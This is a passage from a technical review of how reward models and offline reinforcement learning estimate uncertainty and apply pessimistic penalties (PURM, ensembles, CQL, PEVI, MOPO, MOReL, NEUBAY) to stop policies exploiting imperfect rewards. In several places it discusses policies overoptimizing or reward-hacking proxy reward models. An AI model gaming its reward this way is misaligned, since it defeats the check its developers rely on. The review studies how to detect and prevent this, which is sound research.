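*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, PURM, that learns a spread for each reward from ordinary comparisons. PURM represents the reward for each response as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To predict a preference, it averages the Bradley–Terry formula over many draws from these distributions. When the means differ by two points and there is no spread, the response with the higher mean is predicted to win 88% of the time. If the difference in rewards has a standard deviation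 of 3, this falls to about 72%. Training can therefore fit inconsistent choices by raising σ, but it can also fit them by moving the means closer together, since a gap of 0.94 with no spread also gives 72%.

Sun and colleagues do not use σ directly, because a standard deviation of 10 matters a great deal if rewards differ by one point and very little if they differ by thousands. They measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, and take the average:

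overlap = √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and means one point apart overlap by 0.88. The overlap falls to 0.14 at four points apart and 0.0003 at eight. A response with a greatly inflated score would therefore count as almost certain unless σ grew with the score, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to catch reward hacking. The measure also compares responses to different prompts, so an arbitrary offset for one prompt changes the uncertainty of all its responses. However, the estimate takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through one model and simple arithmetic on stored means and deviations.

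### Which uncertainty justifies a second opinion

PURM's uncertainty estimate rises with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a developer cannot tell from a high reading alone which of them caused it. When Sun and colleagues created aleatoric uncertainty by reversing a growing share of the training labels, the estimate climbed until half were reversed, then fell as the opposite preference became consistent. Epistemic uncertainty also raised the estimate, which was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat.

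An ensemble of classifiers can separate them. The total variance of a yes-or-no preference equals the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, which is epistemic, plus the average of q(1 − q) over members, which is aleatoric. Here are two ensembles of two models that both predict 50% on average:

| Members' predictions | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
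| 5% and 95% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the members agree that readers are evenly split. Xu and colleagues convert a tied verdict from a stronger judge into a reward difference of zero. The reward model had already estimated zero, so calling the judge would change nothing. In the second row, at least one member is badly wrong, and a good verdict would show which. Xu and colleagues' system therefore calls the judge only when u is high.

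The argument depends on the noise reflecting real differences in taste. But labels can also be inconsistent because annotators were hurried or careless, and then a correct answer still exists, as in the reversed-label test. A strong judge could help with these cases, but a rule based only on epistemic uncertainty would not send them to the judge.

### Checking uncertainty against accuracy

A useful uncertainty estimate should be high where the reward model is wrong. Xu and colleagues trained their pairwise model on 6,766 comparisons and tested it on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which contain pairs of responses where the better one is known. They divided the pairs into ten equal groups by uncertainty and measured accuracy in each. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench.

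Such p-values rule out chance, but with 2,985 and 11,943 pairs they correspond to rank correlations of only around −0.2. Even a perfect flag would reach only about −0.6 on RewardBench and −0.8 on RM-Bench, because correctness takes just two values. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge still raised accuracy more than sending random pairs.

The distance measure can miss a large rise in errors. The model was wrong on 12.7% of RewardBench pairs and 32% of RM-Bench pairs, but a cut-off of 1.40 flagged 9.2% of the first and 10.7% of the second. RM-Bench sets style against content, and a model can learn a misplaced preference for style from plenty of familiar data, which a distance measure would not detect. The scores also lie so close together that lowering the cut-off from 1.40 to 1.35 raised the flagged share to about a quarter on both benchmarks. Developers therefore need to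 use current data to set a cut-off that fits the budget.

Pan and colleagues instead kept the half of each test set with the lowest uncertainty and measured the reward model's squared error there. On the HelpSteer ratings, the error was 0.387 for UARM, 0.433 for an ensemble and 0.611 for a standard model on a random half. UARM also had the lowest error on the two other datasets. However, each method made its own predictions and its own selection, so a lower error may reflect better uncertainty estimates, a better reward model or both. Selecting responses on which raters agree also lowers the error, but does not show that the method can detect gaps in the reward model's knowledge.

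*RewardUQ* offers the broadest comparison on common terms. It covers four methods:

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 scoring networks on one frozen model | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of adapter weights | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks on a policy trained directly on comparisons | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | distance formula on a frozen model's embeddings | 32 billion |

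The study trained each method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen3 models and others from versions that earlier developers had tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

Each method gives every response an interval, its reward plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let w be overall accuracy, CT the share of all pairs that are confident and right, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

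CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

A model that is right on 80% of pairs and confident on all of them scores 0.40. A model with the same accuracy scores 0.58 if it is confident and right on 60% of pairs, confident and wrong on 5%, and unsure on the rest. Methods that are unsure mainly where they are wrong therefore score higher.

The Bayesian linear head, one of the methods that needs the least compute, scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that rely on a frozen model did much better when that model was already a reward model. When it was a general-purpose model, they scored below the LoRA ensemble and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to their greater overconfidence.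 Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so that choice, rather than the uncertainty method, may explain some of the weak results in the literature.

The ranking is a limited guide to flagging unreliable rewards. The intervals for two responses can overlap because of offsets between the models' scores, even when the models agree on the difference between the two responses. The study also set the width multiplier separately for different methods, and it did not include SNGP, quantile intervals or PURM. Finally, it used fixed responses, whereas a policy in training produces responses selected for their high scores.

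Zhang and colleagues did test on such responses. They used a 13-billion-parameter model as the gold reward, trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on its labels, and recorded samples every ten steps as they trained a policy against the proxy. Their last-layer uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, and on a summarisation dataset its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap. Adding two more models did not fix this. The smaller models were probably worse judges already, so the result is stronger evidence for using one large model instead of several small ones with equal compute than for the uncertainty formula.

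### Choosing which comparisons to label

Researchers also test uncertainty estimates through active learning, in which a system picks examples for people to label next. If the estimates show where the model lacks knowledge, labeling the examples picked with them should improve the model more than labeling examples picked at random.

Gleave and Irving ran this test on summaries of Reddit posts. Their system chose 4,096 comparisons to label from a pool of 92,858, each time drawing 16 at random and taking the one that looked most informative. One rule chose the comparison with the prediction nearest 50%. Another chose the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and a third picked a random ensemble member and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. None of the three rules did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

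To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then knew the aleatoric uncertainty of every comparison exactly and could measure the error in a new ensemble's predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and the higher figure means that disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Offsets cannot explain the weak correlation, because they measured disagreement over predicted preferences, not scores. Gleave and Irving suspect that members copied from one pretrained model are too alike. The average predictions were well calibrated, in that summaries given a 70% chance won about 70% of the time. Good overall calibration therefore does not show that a model's uncertainty identifies its errors. The experiments covered one narrow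 task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

Results since then are mixed. *RewardUQ*'s finding about starting models suggests that some of the weakness is avoidable. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection with deep ensembles clearly beat random selection, while selection with dropout did not. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), reward models that score each step of a solution did better when trained on 256,000 examples from an actively selected set than on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that random selection was hard to beat with a rule that selects by the policy's uncertainty and then by the gap in reward, in a setting where the policy learns directly from new comparisons.

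*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) offers an explanation for some of the failures. Several established selection methods found high-quality responses, but the two responses in each pair were too similar in quality, so the resulting data trained worse models than randomly selected data did. Methods that looked for a large gap in quality did better than random selection. An uncertain comparison is therefore not always useful for training, and an estimate's failure in active learning is not enough to show that it would flag unreliable rewards poorly. Gleave and Irving's direct measurement of error is the stronger evidence against small ensembles built from one pretrained model.

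## Penalties on poorly covered states in offline and model-based reinforcement learning

Suppose an offline learner has to choose between two actions. From the recorded data it estimates that action A is worth 5, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and that action B is worth 7, with an uncertainty of 3. The choice depends on how the learner applies caution:

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
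| No penalty | 5 | 7 | B |
| Subtract 2 from both | 3 | 5 | B |
| Subtract the uncertainty | 4.8 | 4 | A |
| Subtract 4 if the uncertainty is above 1 | 5 | 3 | A |

A constant penalty of any size leaves the choice unchanged. The graded discount in the third row changes the choice to A once the learner multiplies the uncertainty by more than about 0.71, and the gate in the fourth row does so once it subtracts more than 2 points.

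Whether A is the better choice depends partly on how many other actions the learner considered. If B was the only alternative and its estimate is unbiased, 7 is a fair guess at its value. But if there are a hundred rarely tried actions, all truly worth 0, and their estimates have a standard error of 3, the highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. An estimate of 7 for the best-looking action is then no evidence that the action is good. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the errors in the estimates and the choice of action.

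### One coefficient for every state

Offline methods rarely subtract a literal constant. The best-known method with a single setting for all states is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, which ordinary training pulls towards a target T(s, a), the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next action. CQL adds a term that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the dataset. Training minimises

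α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q − T)²

with the same coefficient α everywhere. If training can adjust each Q-value independently, the minimum is at

Q(s, a) = T(s, a) − α · (π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1)

where π is the current policy and π_b(a | s) is the share of the records for state s in which the action was a. Take α = 1 and an action that the policy chooses 80% of the time but that makes up 10% of the records. Its value falls by 7 points. The only other action, which the policy chooses 20% of the time and which makes up 90% of the records, gains 0.78.

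The penalty thus varies between actions even though the coefficient does not. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) describes the ratio minus one as CQL's implicit measure of uncertainty. This measure is crude because it ignores the amount of data. An action that makes up 10% of a state's records gets the same penalty whether the state has ten records or ten thousand. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the estimated value of the policy below its true value, and that more data reduces the α required. But α must be large enough for the state that requires the highest value, and CQL applies that same α to every state.

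Raising the values of recorded actions already makes CQL less pessimistic. The simpler version only lowers values, and Levine and colleagues report that it tends to underestimate too much. Even the full version lowers the value of a state by an amount that depends on how much the policy differs from the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this amount, for α = 1, as

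Σ (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s))² / π_b(a | s)

summed over actions. In the example it is 5.4 points, and it is zero for a policy that copies the data. If the records come from someone acting at random, any good policy has to differ from them a great deal, and so incurs a large penalty. The same paper mixed random data with expert data on two simulated movement tasks and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. Part of that fall may simply reflect the smaller share of expert data.

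Kumar and colleagues nonetheless report that CQL often reached two to five times the final reward of earlier methods, especially on data that mixed several kinds of behaviour.

### A penalty that shrinks with data

Jin and colleagues analyse a method that does take the amount of data into account, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It works backwards from the last step of a task:

1. Estimate each action's value from the data, as its immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
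2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) for uncertainty.
3. Clip the result so that it is neither negative nor higher than the most reward that the remaining steps could give.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as the state's value when processing the step before.

When rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the penalty is a scale β times the distance formula that Zhang and colleagues later applied to the last layer of a reward model, with the features in place of the embedding. If each state-action pair has its own feature and the small constant in the formula is 1, the penalty reduces to β / √(n + 1), where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. The penalty is β for a pair with no records, β/2 for one with three and β/10 for one with 99.

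Jin and colleagues prove that if Γ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of Γ along the best policy's path. Poor coverage elsewhere does not weaken this guarantee. In the two-action example, if the uncertainties are guaranteed limits on the error, the learner loses at most 0.4 when A is truly best and at most 6 when B is.

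A pessimistic learner needs data on one good policy, but not on all the bad ones. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, describe this as arguably the weakest assumption under which offline learning can find the best policy. The strongest common assumption requires records of every action in every reachable state. A penalty cannot make up for data that omit what a good policy would do. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends that developers estimate coverage before they deploy a policy and hold back the whole policy when coverage is poor.

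The guarantee requires the penalty to exceed every error at once. In the linear case, β grows with the number of features times the number of steps, so the penalties can be very large. For deep networks, no comparable formula is known to cover all the errors. Practical methods therefore estimate the uncertainty in some other way and tune its weight, so the proof no longer applies to them.

### Disagreement between value estimates

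Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the formula with an ensemble. Their method, PBRL, trains K separate Q-functions and takes the standard deviation of their estimates as the uncertainty U(s, a). For a recorded step that leads from state s to state s′ with reward r, the training target for the k-th Q-function is

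r + γ · ( Q_k(s′, a′) − β_in · U(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′, γ discounts later rewards, and β_in weights the penalty. The penalty applies to the next action because the recorded action is in the data, where the Q-functions mostly agree.

Bai and colleagues found that this was not enough. The targets only train the Q-functions on recorded actions, so nothing directly controls the estimates for other actions. PBRL therefore also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states. Their true outcomes are unknown, so the target is the current estimate minus a penalty, with a floor at zero:

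max( 0, Q_k(s, a) − β_ood · U(s, a) )

When β_ood is 1, an estimate of 7 with a disagreement of 3 gets a target of 4, while the same estimate with a disagreement of 0.2 gets 6.8. β_ood starts high, when the values and their uncertainties are both inaccurate, and falls during training.

The difference from CQL matters most for an action that is missing from the data but close to actions in it. CQL tends to avoid such an action, whereas PBRL penalises it only slightly if the ensemble agrees on its value, so the policy can still choose it. Bai and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robot tasks. They also show that in the linear case the ensemble's spread estimates PEVI's penalty, up to a scaling factor. There is no such result for deep networks, and Gleave and Irving found that disagreement between reward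 models can correlate only weakly with error.

A larger weight does not make up for a poor uncertainty estimate. Suppose the opening example had a third action, C, which is truly worth 1 but which the learner estimates at 6, with a wrongly low uncertainty of 0.1. The learner would pick B with a weight below about 0.34 and C with any higher weight, so no weight would lead it to A. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the general problem that as the weight grows, the reward matters less and less, until the policy just chooses the lowest estimated uncertainty, even where that estimate is wrong.

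Their alternative, deep-SPIBB, uses the uncertainty to limit how far the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour. In each state the policy must satisfy

Σ u(s, a) · | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) | ≤ ε

This is almost literally a conservatism budget, and changing an action's probability uses more of it when the action is more uncertain. With ε at 0.32 and the uncertainties of the opening example, the policy can move at most 10 percentage points of probability from A to B. If B's uncertainty were also 0.2, it could move 80 points. Setting ε to zero reproduces the recorded behaviour however bad the uncertainty estimates are, which no penalty weight can guarantee.

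Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested deep-SPIBB on two simple control tasks and on Atari games. It consistently did better than a penalty that used the same uncertainty estimates. On the easier control task, balancing a pole, the estimates were better and deep-SPIBB also clearly beat CQL. Falling back on recorded behaviour is safe only if that behaviour was reasonable.

### Adapting caution state by state

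*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies the degree of pessimism. It starts from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which sets the value of each state using only recorded actions. The value is an expectile, a kind of lopsided average with a setting τ between 0 and 1. Training gives weight τ to Q-values above the estimate and 1 − τ to those below it. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, τ = 0.5 gives a value of 5, the ordinary mean, and τ = 0.9 gives 9. A high τ is optimistic because it assumes the policy will find the better recorded actions. IQL uses the same τ for all states.

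UNIQ chooses τ separately for each state:

1. It trains three value estimates at each of three expectiles, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The standard deviation of the three estimates at 0.7 is the raw uncertainty σ(s).
2. It holds out a fifth of the data. For each held-out step, it measures the gap between the estimated value of the state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The 90th percentile of these gaps is a scale q, and the scaled uncertainty is u(s) = σ(s) / q. The system recalculates q every 5,000 training steps.
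3. It converts the scaled uncertainty to an expectile. With the settings used for most tasks, the formula is

τ(s) = 0.5 + 0.4 / (1 + exp(5 · (u(s) − 1)))

The expectile is 0.87 for a state with u = 0.5, 0.70 for u = 1, and 0.53 for u = 1.5. It falls smoothly but steeply as u rises, so the rule behaves much like a soft threshold. UNIQ also subtracts κ · σ from the value of the next state when it trains the Q-function, where κ is 0 or 0.5 depending on the task.

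The second step divides every σ by the same number so that one curve can work on tasks with different reward scales. This doesn't change how the states rank by uncertainty. The step is adapted from conformal prediction, the method that Pan and colleagues use for reward intervals, but it gives no guarantee for individual states.

Upadhyay compared UNIQ with published scores for other methods on nine D4RL tasks, in which simulated robots learn to run, hop or walk. A random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

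| Method | Form of caution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | one expectile for all states | 81.6 |
| UNIQ | expectile that falls with estimated uncertainty | 85.2 |
| ReBRAC | uniform penalties for departing from recorded actions, carefully tuned | 89.7 |
| EDAC | lowest of many value estimates | 92.9 |

UNIQ did better than IQL on all nine tasks, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. The gains were small on the running robot and larger on the hopping and walking robots. Upadhyay explains that coverage is more uneven in the hopping and walking data, so adapting to it can help more.

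The other two rows complicate the case for adaptive caution. ReBRAC applies the same penalty coefficients in every state and still scores 4.5 points more than UNIQ, so tuning a uniform penalty well can help more than this form of adaptation. EDAC, which scores highest, is also adaptive. It trains between about ten and fifty Q-functions, encourages them to differ, and uses the lowest estimate. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of fifty about 2.25. Taking the minimum therefore has the same effect as subtracting a penalty that grows in proportion to the disagreement. Upadhyay estimates that EDAC needs ten times as much memory as UNIQ. The methods also differ in many ways other than their form of caution, so the table cannot show which form is best.

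Upadhyay's ablation, which changes one part of the method at a time, should be more informative. It covers four tasks. In one set of runs, the same penalty weight κ applied to all of them:

| κ | Running, medium data | Hopping, medium data | Hopping, replay data | Walking, medium data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
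| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

"Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data from everything logged while that policy was training. Upadhyay concludes that no single weight suits every task, because a weight of 1 works well for walking and ruins hopping on replay data. But a weight of 0 scores best on both of those tasks, so they don't support the conclusion. The two hopping datasets are better evidence, since raising the weight from 0 to 1 adds 9.5 points on medium data and removes 44.4 on replay data.

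Each number in the ablation comes from one training run, and results may vary a great deal between random seeds. On hopping with replay data, the full method scored 59.3 in the ablation but 101.6 in the main comparison, which averages three seeds. That difference is nearly as large as the collapse the ablation is meant to explain.

The ablation also gives little evidence that adapting to each state helps. With a single ensemble member, the disagreement is always zero, so neither the expectile nor the penalty can respond to the state. That version averaged 59.1 over the four tasks, compared with 59.4 for the full method. With a penalty weight of 1 on every task, a fixed expectile averaged about 49 and the adaptive expectile averaged 48.0. The full method used a penalty weight chosen for each task. UNIQ's advantage over IQL may therefore come more from choosing settings for each task than from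 adapting to states within a task.

### Penalties and gates in learned simulators

When a policy trains in a learned simulator, the developer can also change the reward for any step that the simulator predicts poorly. The two standard methods, both from 2020, do this in different ways.

*MOPO* (2020) uses a graded discount. It replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the simulator's error and λ is constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains that u is typically the disagreement within an ensemble of simulators, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. MOPO's guarantee resembles PEVI's: the learned policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to steps with low uncertainty.

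*MOReL* (2020) classifies every pair of state and action as known or unknown. Known pairs keep their full reward, while an unknown pair sends the simulation permanently to an artificial halt state with a large negative reward. In practice, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, several simulators each predict the next state, and the pair is unknown if the two predictions furthest apart differ by more than a threshold.

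MOPO and MOReL can produce different policies even with the same uncertainty estimates. For example, suppose a simulated route earns one point per step for 100 steps, with an uncertainty of 5 at the tenth step and none elsewhere, while a well-covered alternative earns 90 points. With λ at 1, MOPO's penalty lowers the first route's total to 95 points, so the policy still takes it. The policy would switch to the alternative only if λ were above 2. MOReL halts the first route at the tenth step, so its policy takes the alternative.

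The gate suits this case better, because an error at one step undermines everything after it. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the robot clears a gap, the imagined robot lands on familiar ground on the other side. The simulators' predictions agree there, so the later rewards carry almost no penalty, although the real robot would never collect them.

A graded discount handles many small uncertainties better than a gate does. If the threshold is 1 and a route has ten steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.9, the gate applies no penalty, while a discount with λ = 1 subtracts 9 points. A policy trained against a gate can also gain by staying just below the threshold, where it receives no penalty.

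Later work has kept both forms. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's discount with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, to train policies that run on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulations at unreliable steps, as MOReL does, but its halt state gives a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. This suits tasks with positive rewards, because halting forfeits them, but if every step has a negative reward, the policy could learn to seek the halt state.

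COMBO, a 2021 method from several of the researchers behind MOPO, avoids uncertainty estimates on the grounds that they are unreliable for deep networks. It applies CQL's idea to simulated data, lowering the values of simulated actions and raising those of recorded ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for 12 D4RL datasets, on which COMBO averaged 66.8 and MOPO 70.3. COMBO scored much higher on hopping with medium data (97.2 to 62.8) but much lower on walking with replay data (56.0 to 85.6). Avoiding uncertainty estimates brought no overall gain in this comparison, although their unreliability is a real problem. The best conservative method in the comparison, VIPO from 2025, averaged 83.6.

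*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO and MOReL both take the reward function as given. Both methods penalize steps that the simulator may predict wrongly, so neither would penalize a wrong reward in a well-covered state.

### The case against pessimism

The opening example can also be used to argue for choosing B. Treat the uncertainties as hard limits, so that A is worth between 4.8 and 5.2 and B between 4 and 10. Choosing A guarantees at least 4.8, while choosing B guarantees only 4. But a learner that chooses A could miss out on 5.2 points, if A is worth 4.8 and B is worth 10, whereas a learner that chooses B can miss out on at most 1.2. Pessimism improves the worst outcome, but it can greatly increase the missed opportunity, which is called regret.

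Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study regret for a single choice among k actions. Each rule that they consider picks the action with the highest score

average recorded reward + α / √n

where n is the number of times the data contain the action. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. They prove that, within a certain range of α, all these rules have nearly the same worst-case guarantee, and that no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor. The least-tried action sets the limit. In one possible world that action is the best and a pessimist misses it. In another it is poor and an optimist falls for it. The data may not distinguish the two.

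The result still holds if α differs between actions, so it covers rules that penalise only some actions. In the worst case, these rules are neither better nor worse than uniform ones.

This does not contradict Jin and colleagues, who also prove that pessimism is optimal in the worst case. They judge a method relative to how well the data cover the best policy, so they expect less of it when coverage is poor. Xiao and colleagues get a similar result when they weight each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. Pessimism is nearly optimal by that measure, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

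Worst cases also say little about typical ones. Pessimism does well if at least one good action is well covered. Optimism does well only if there is a good action and all the worse ones are well covered, which is a much stricter condition. Xiao and colleagues consider datasets that cover a random m of the k actions thoroughly and barely touch the rest. The probability that pessimism has the better regret bound is at least

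1 − m! · (k − m)! / k!

This is 50% with two actions, one of them well covered, and 99.6% with ten actions, five of them well covered. The simulations showed the same pattern in actual regret. A choice between two actions is thus the least favourable case for pessimism, and real policies usually choose among many more. However, the analysis covers only single decisions, not the long sequences in which errors compound.

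Ni and colleagues argue against penalties on practical grounds, starting with an example of two slot machines. The data contain many plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time, and none of the second. An ensemble trained on these data is roughly ten times as uncertain about the second machine as about the first, so a large enough penalty makes the policy always play the first. Without a penalty, the policy trains on many guesses about the second machine, some better than the first and some worse. It learns to try the second machine briefly, remember the results and settle on the better one. Over 100 plays, this earns slightly less than always playing the first machine if the second is worse, and far more if the second is better.

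Their full method, NEUBAY, does the same with learned simulators. It trains an ensemble of 100 simulators, picks one at random for each simulated run, and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. It applies no penalty to rewards or values. After deployment, the policy can infer from what happens which simulator is closest to reality.

NEUBAY still has a gate, but unlike MOReL's, it imposes no penalty. A simulated run stops when the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the dataset, and the learner uses its ordinary value estimate in place of the remaining rewards. These estimates are often too high, so it helps to use them late in a run, when discounting reduces their weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. The simulations ran for hundreds of steps on many tasks.

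When Ni and colleagues made the gate stricter, so that it cut off the most uncertain 10% of recorded steps, the average score on the 12 D4RL movement datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Runs became short, so the learner relied more on its value estimates, which rose far above what the policy could achieve. Applying a gate more often is therefore not always more cautious, because the effect depends on what the system does after the gate closes. Here it switched to the value estimates, which were less reliable.

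Overall, NEUBAY was competitive with conservative methods on some benchmarks and well behind on others:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method that uses a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL movement | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robotic hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, a robot in a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY achieved the best mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, with statistically significant gains on three of them. Its results varied with data coverage. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

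Ni and colleagues also added a penalty in the style of MOPO to their own method, which comes closer to a direct test of conservatism than a comparison between different algorithms:

| Penalty weight | D4RL movement | NeoRL movement | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
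| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The last two columns leave out tasks on which the method scored zero. On D4RL, a light penalty made almost no difference and a heavy one lowered scores considerably. The test favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version and kept them fixed. The averages also hide large effects on single datasets. On the hopping task with medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On low-quality data, heavy penalties made the results significantly worse on 6 of 8 datasets.

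NEUBAY's way of handling uncertainty requires a setting where the policy can safely experiment after deployment. Trying an unknown slot machine a few times loses little money, but an untried drug dose could do lasting harm on the first attempt, so the policy might have no chance to learn from the mistake.

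## Lowering a reward in proportion to its uncertainty

The simplest graded discount in language-model training subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the score of a whole response, whereas MOPO subtracts it from the reward for each step.

### Three ways to score with an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one reward:

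| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | average score r̄ |
| Worst case | lowest score |
| Variance-penalised | r̄ − λ · s² |

Here s² is the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from r̄), and λ sets its weight. One model that greatly overrates a response still pulls up the average, so the mean rule is not cautious. The worst-case rule prevents this if at least one model does not overrate the response, and it needs no tuning. But if one model scores every response to a prompt lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest and the other models have no effect.

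Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the truth. In their experiment, this model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and each of the five proxy models in the main runs had 44 million. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than single models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold reward still fell as n grew when using the mean rule, but not when using either of the two cautious rules.

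In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in gold reward but did not prevent it. Adding a uniform KL penalty to these rules, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the fall with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient twenty times larger (0.2) and ended with a much lower gold reward.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the models' scores as possible values of the true reward, with probabilities pᵢ, and imagine an opponent who shifts probability towards the low ones. Shifting it to new probabilities qᵢ costs the opponent β times the KL divergence, so the opponent minimises

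Σ qᵢ rᵢ + β · Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The minimum is at qᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of pᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/β). The logarithm of qᵢ/pᵢ is then −rᵢ/β − log Z. Substituting this cancels the rewards and leaves −β · log Z. With equally likely models, the cautious reward is therefore

−β · log( average of exp(−r/β) )

When β is very large, the penalty for shifting probability is too high for the opponent to shift any, and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the worst case. Between these extremes, the formula expands to r̄ − s²/(2β) plus further terms that depend on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution those terms are zero, so the formula reduces to the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β).

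Suppose eight of ten models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian shortcut, r̄ − s²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

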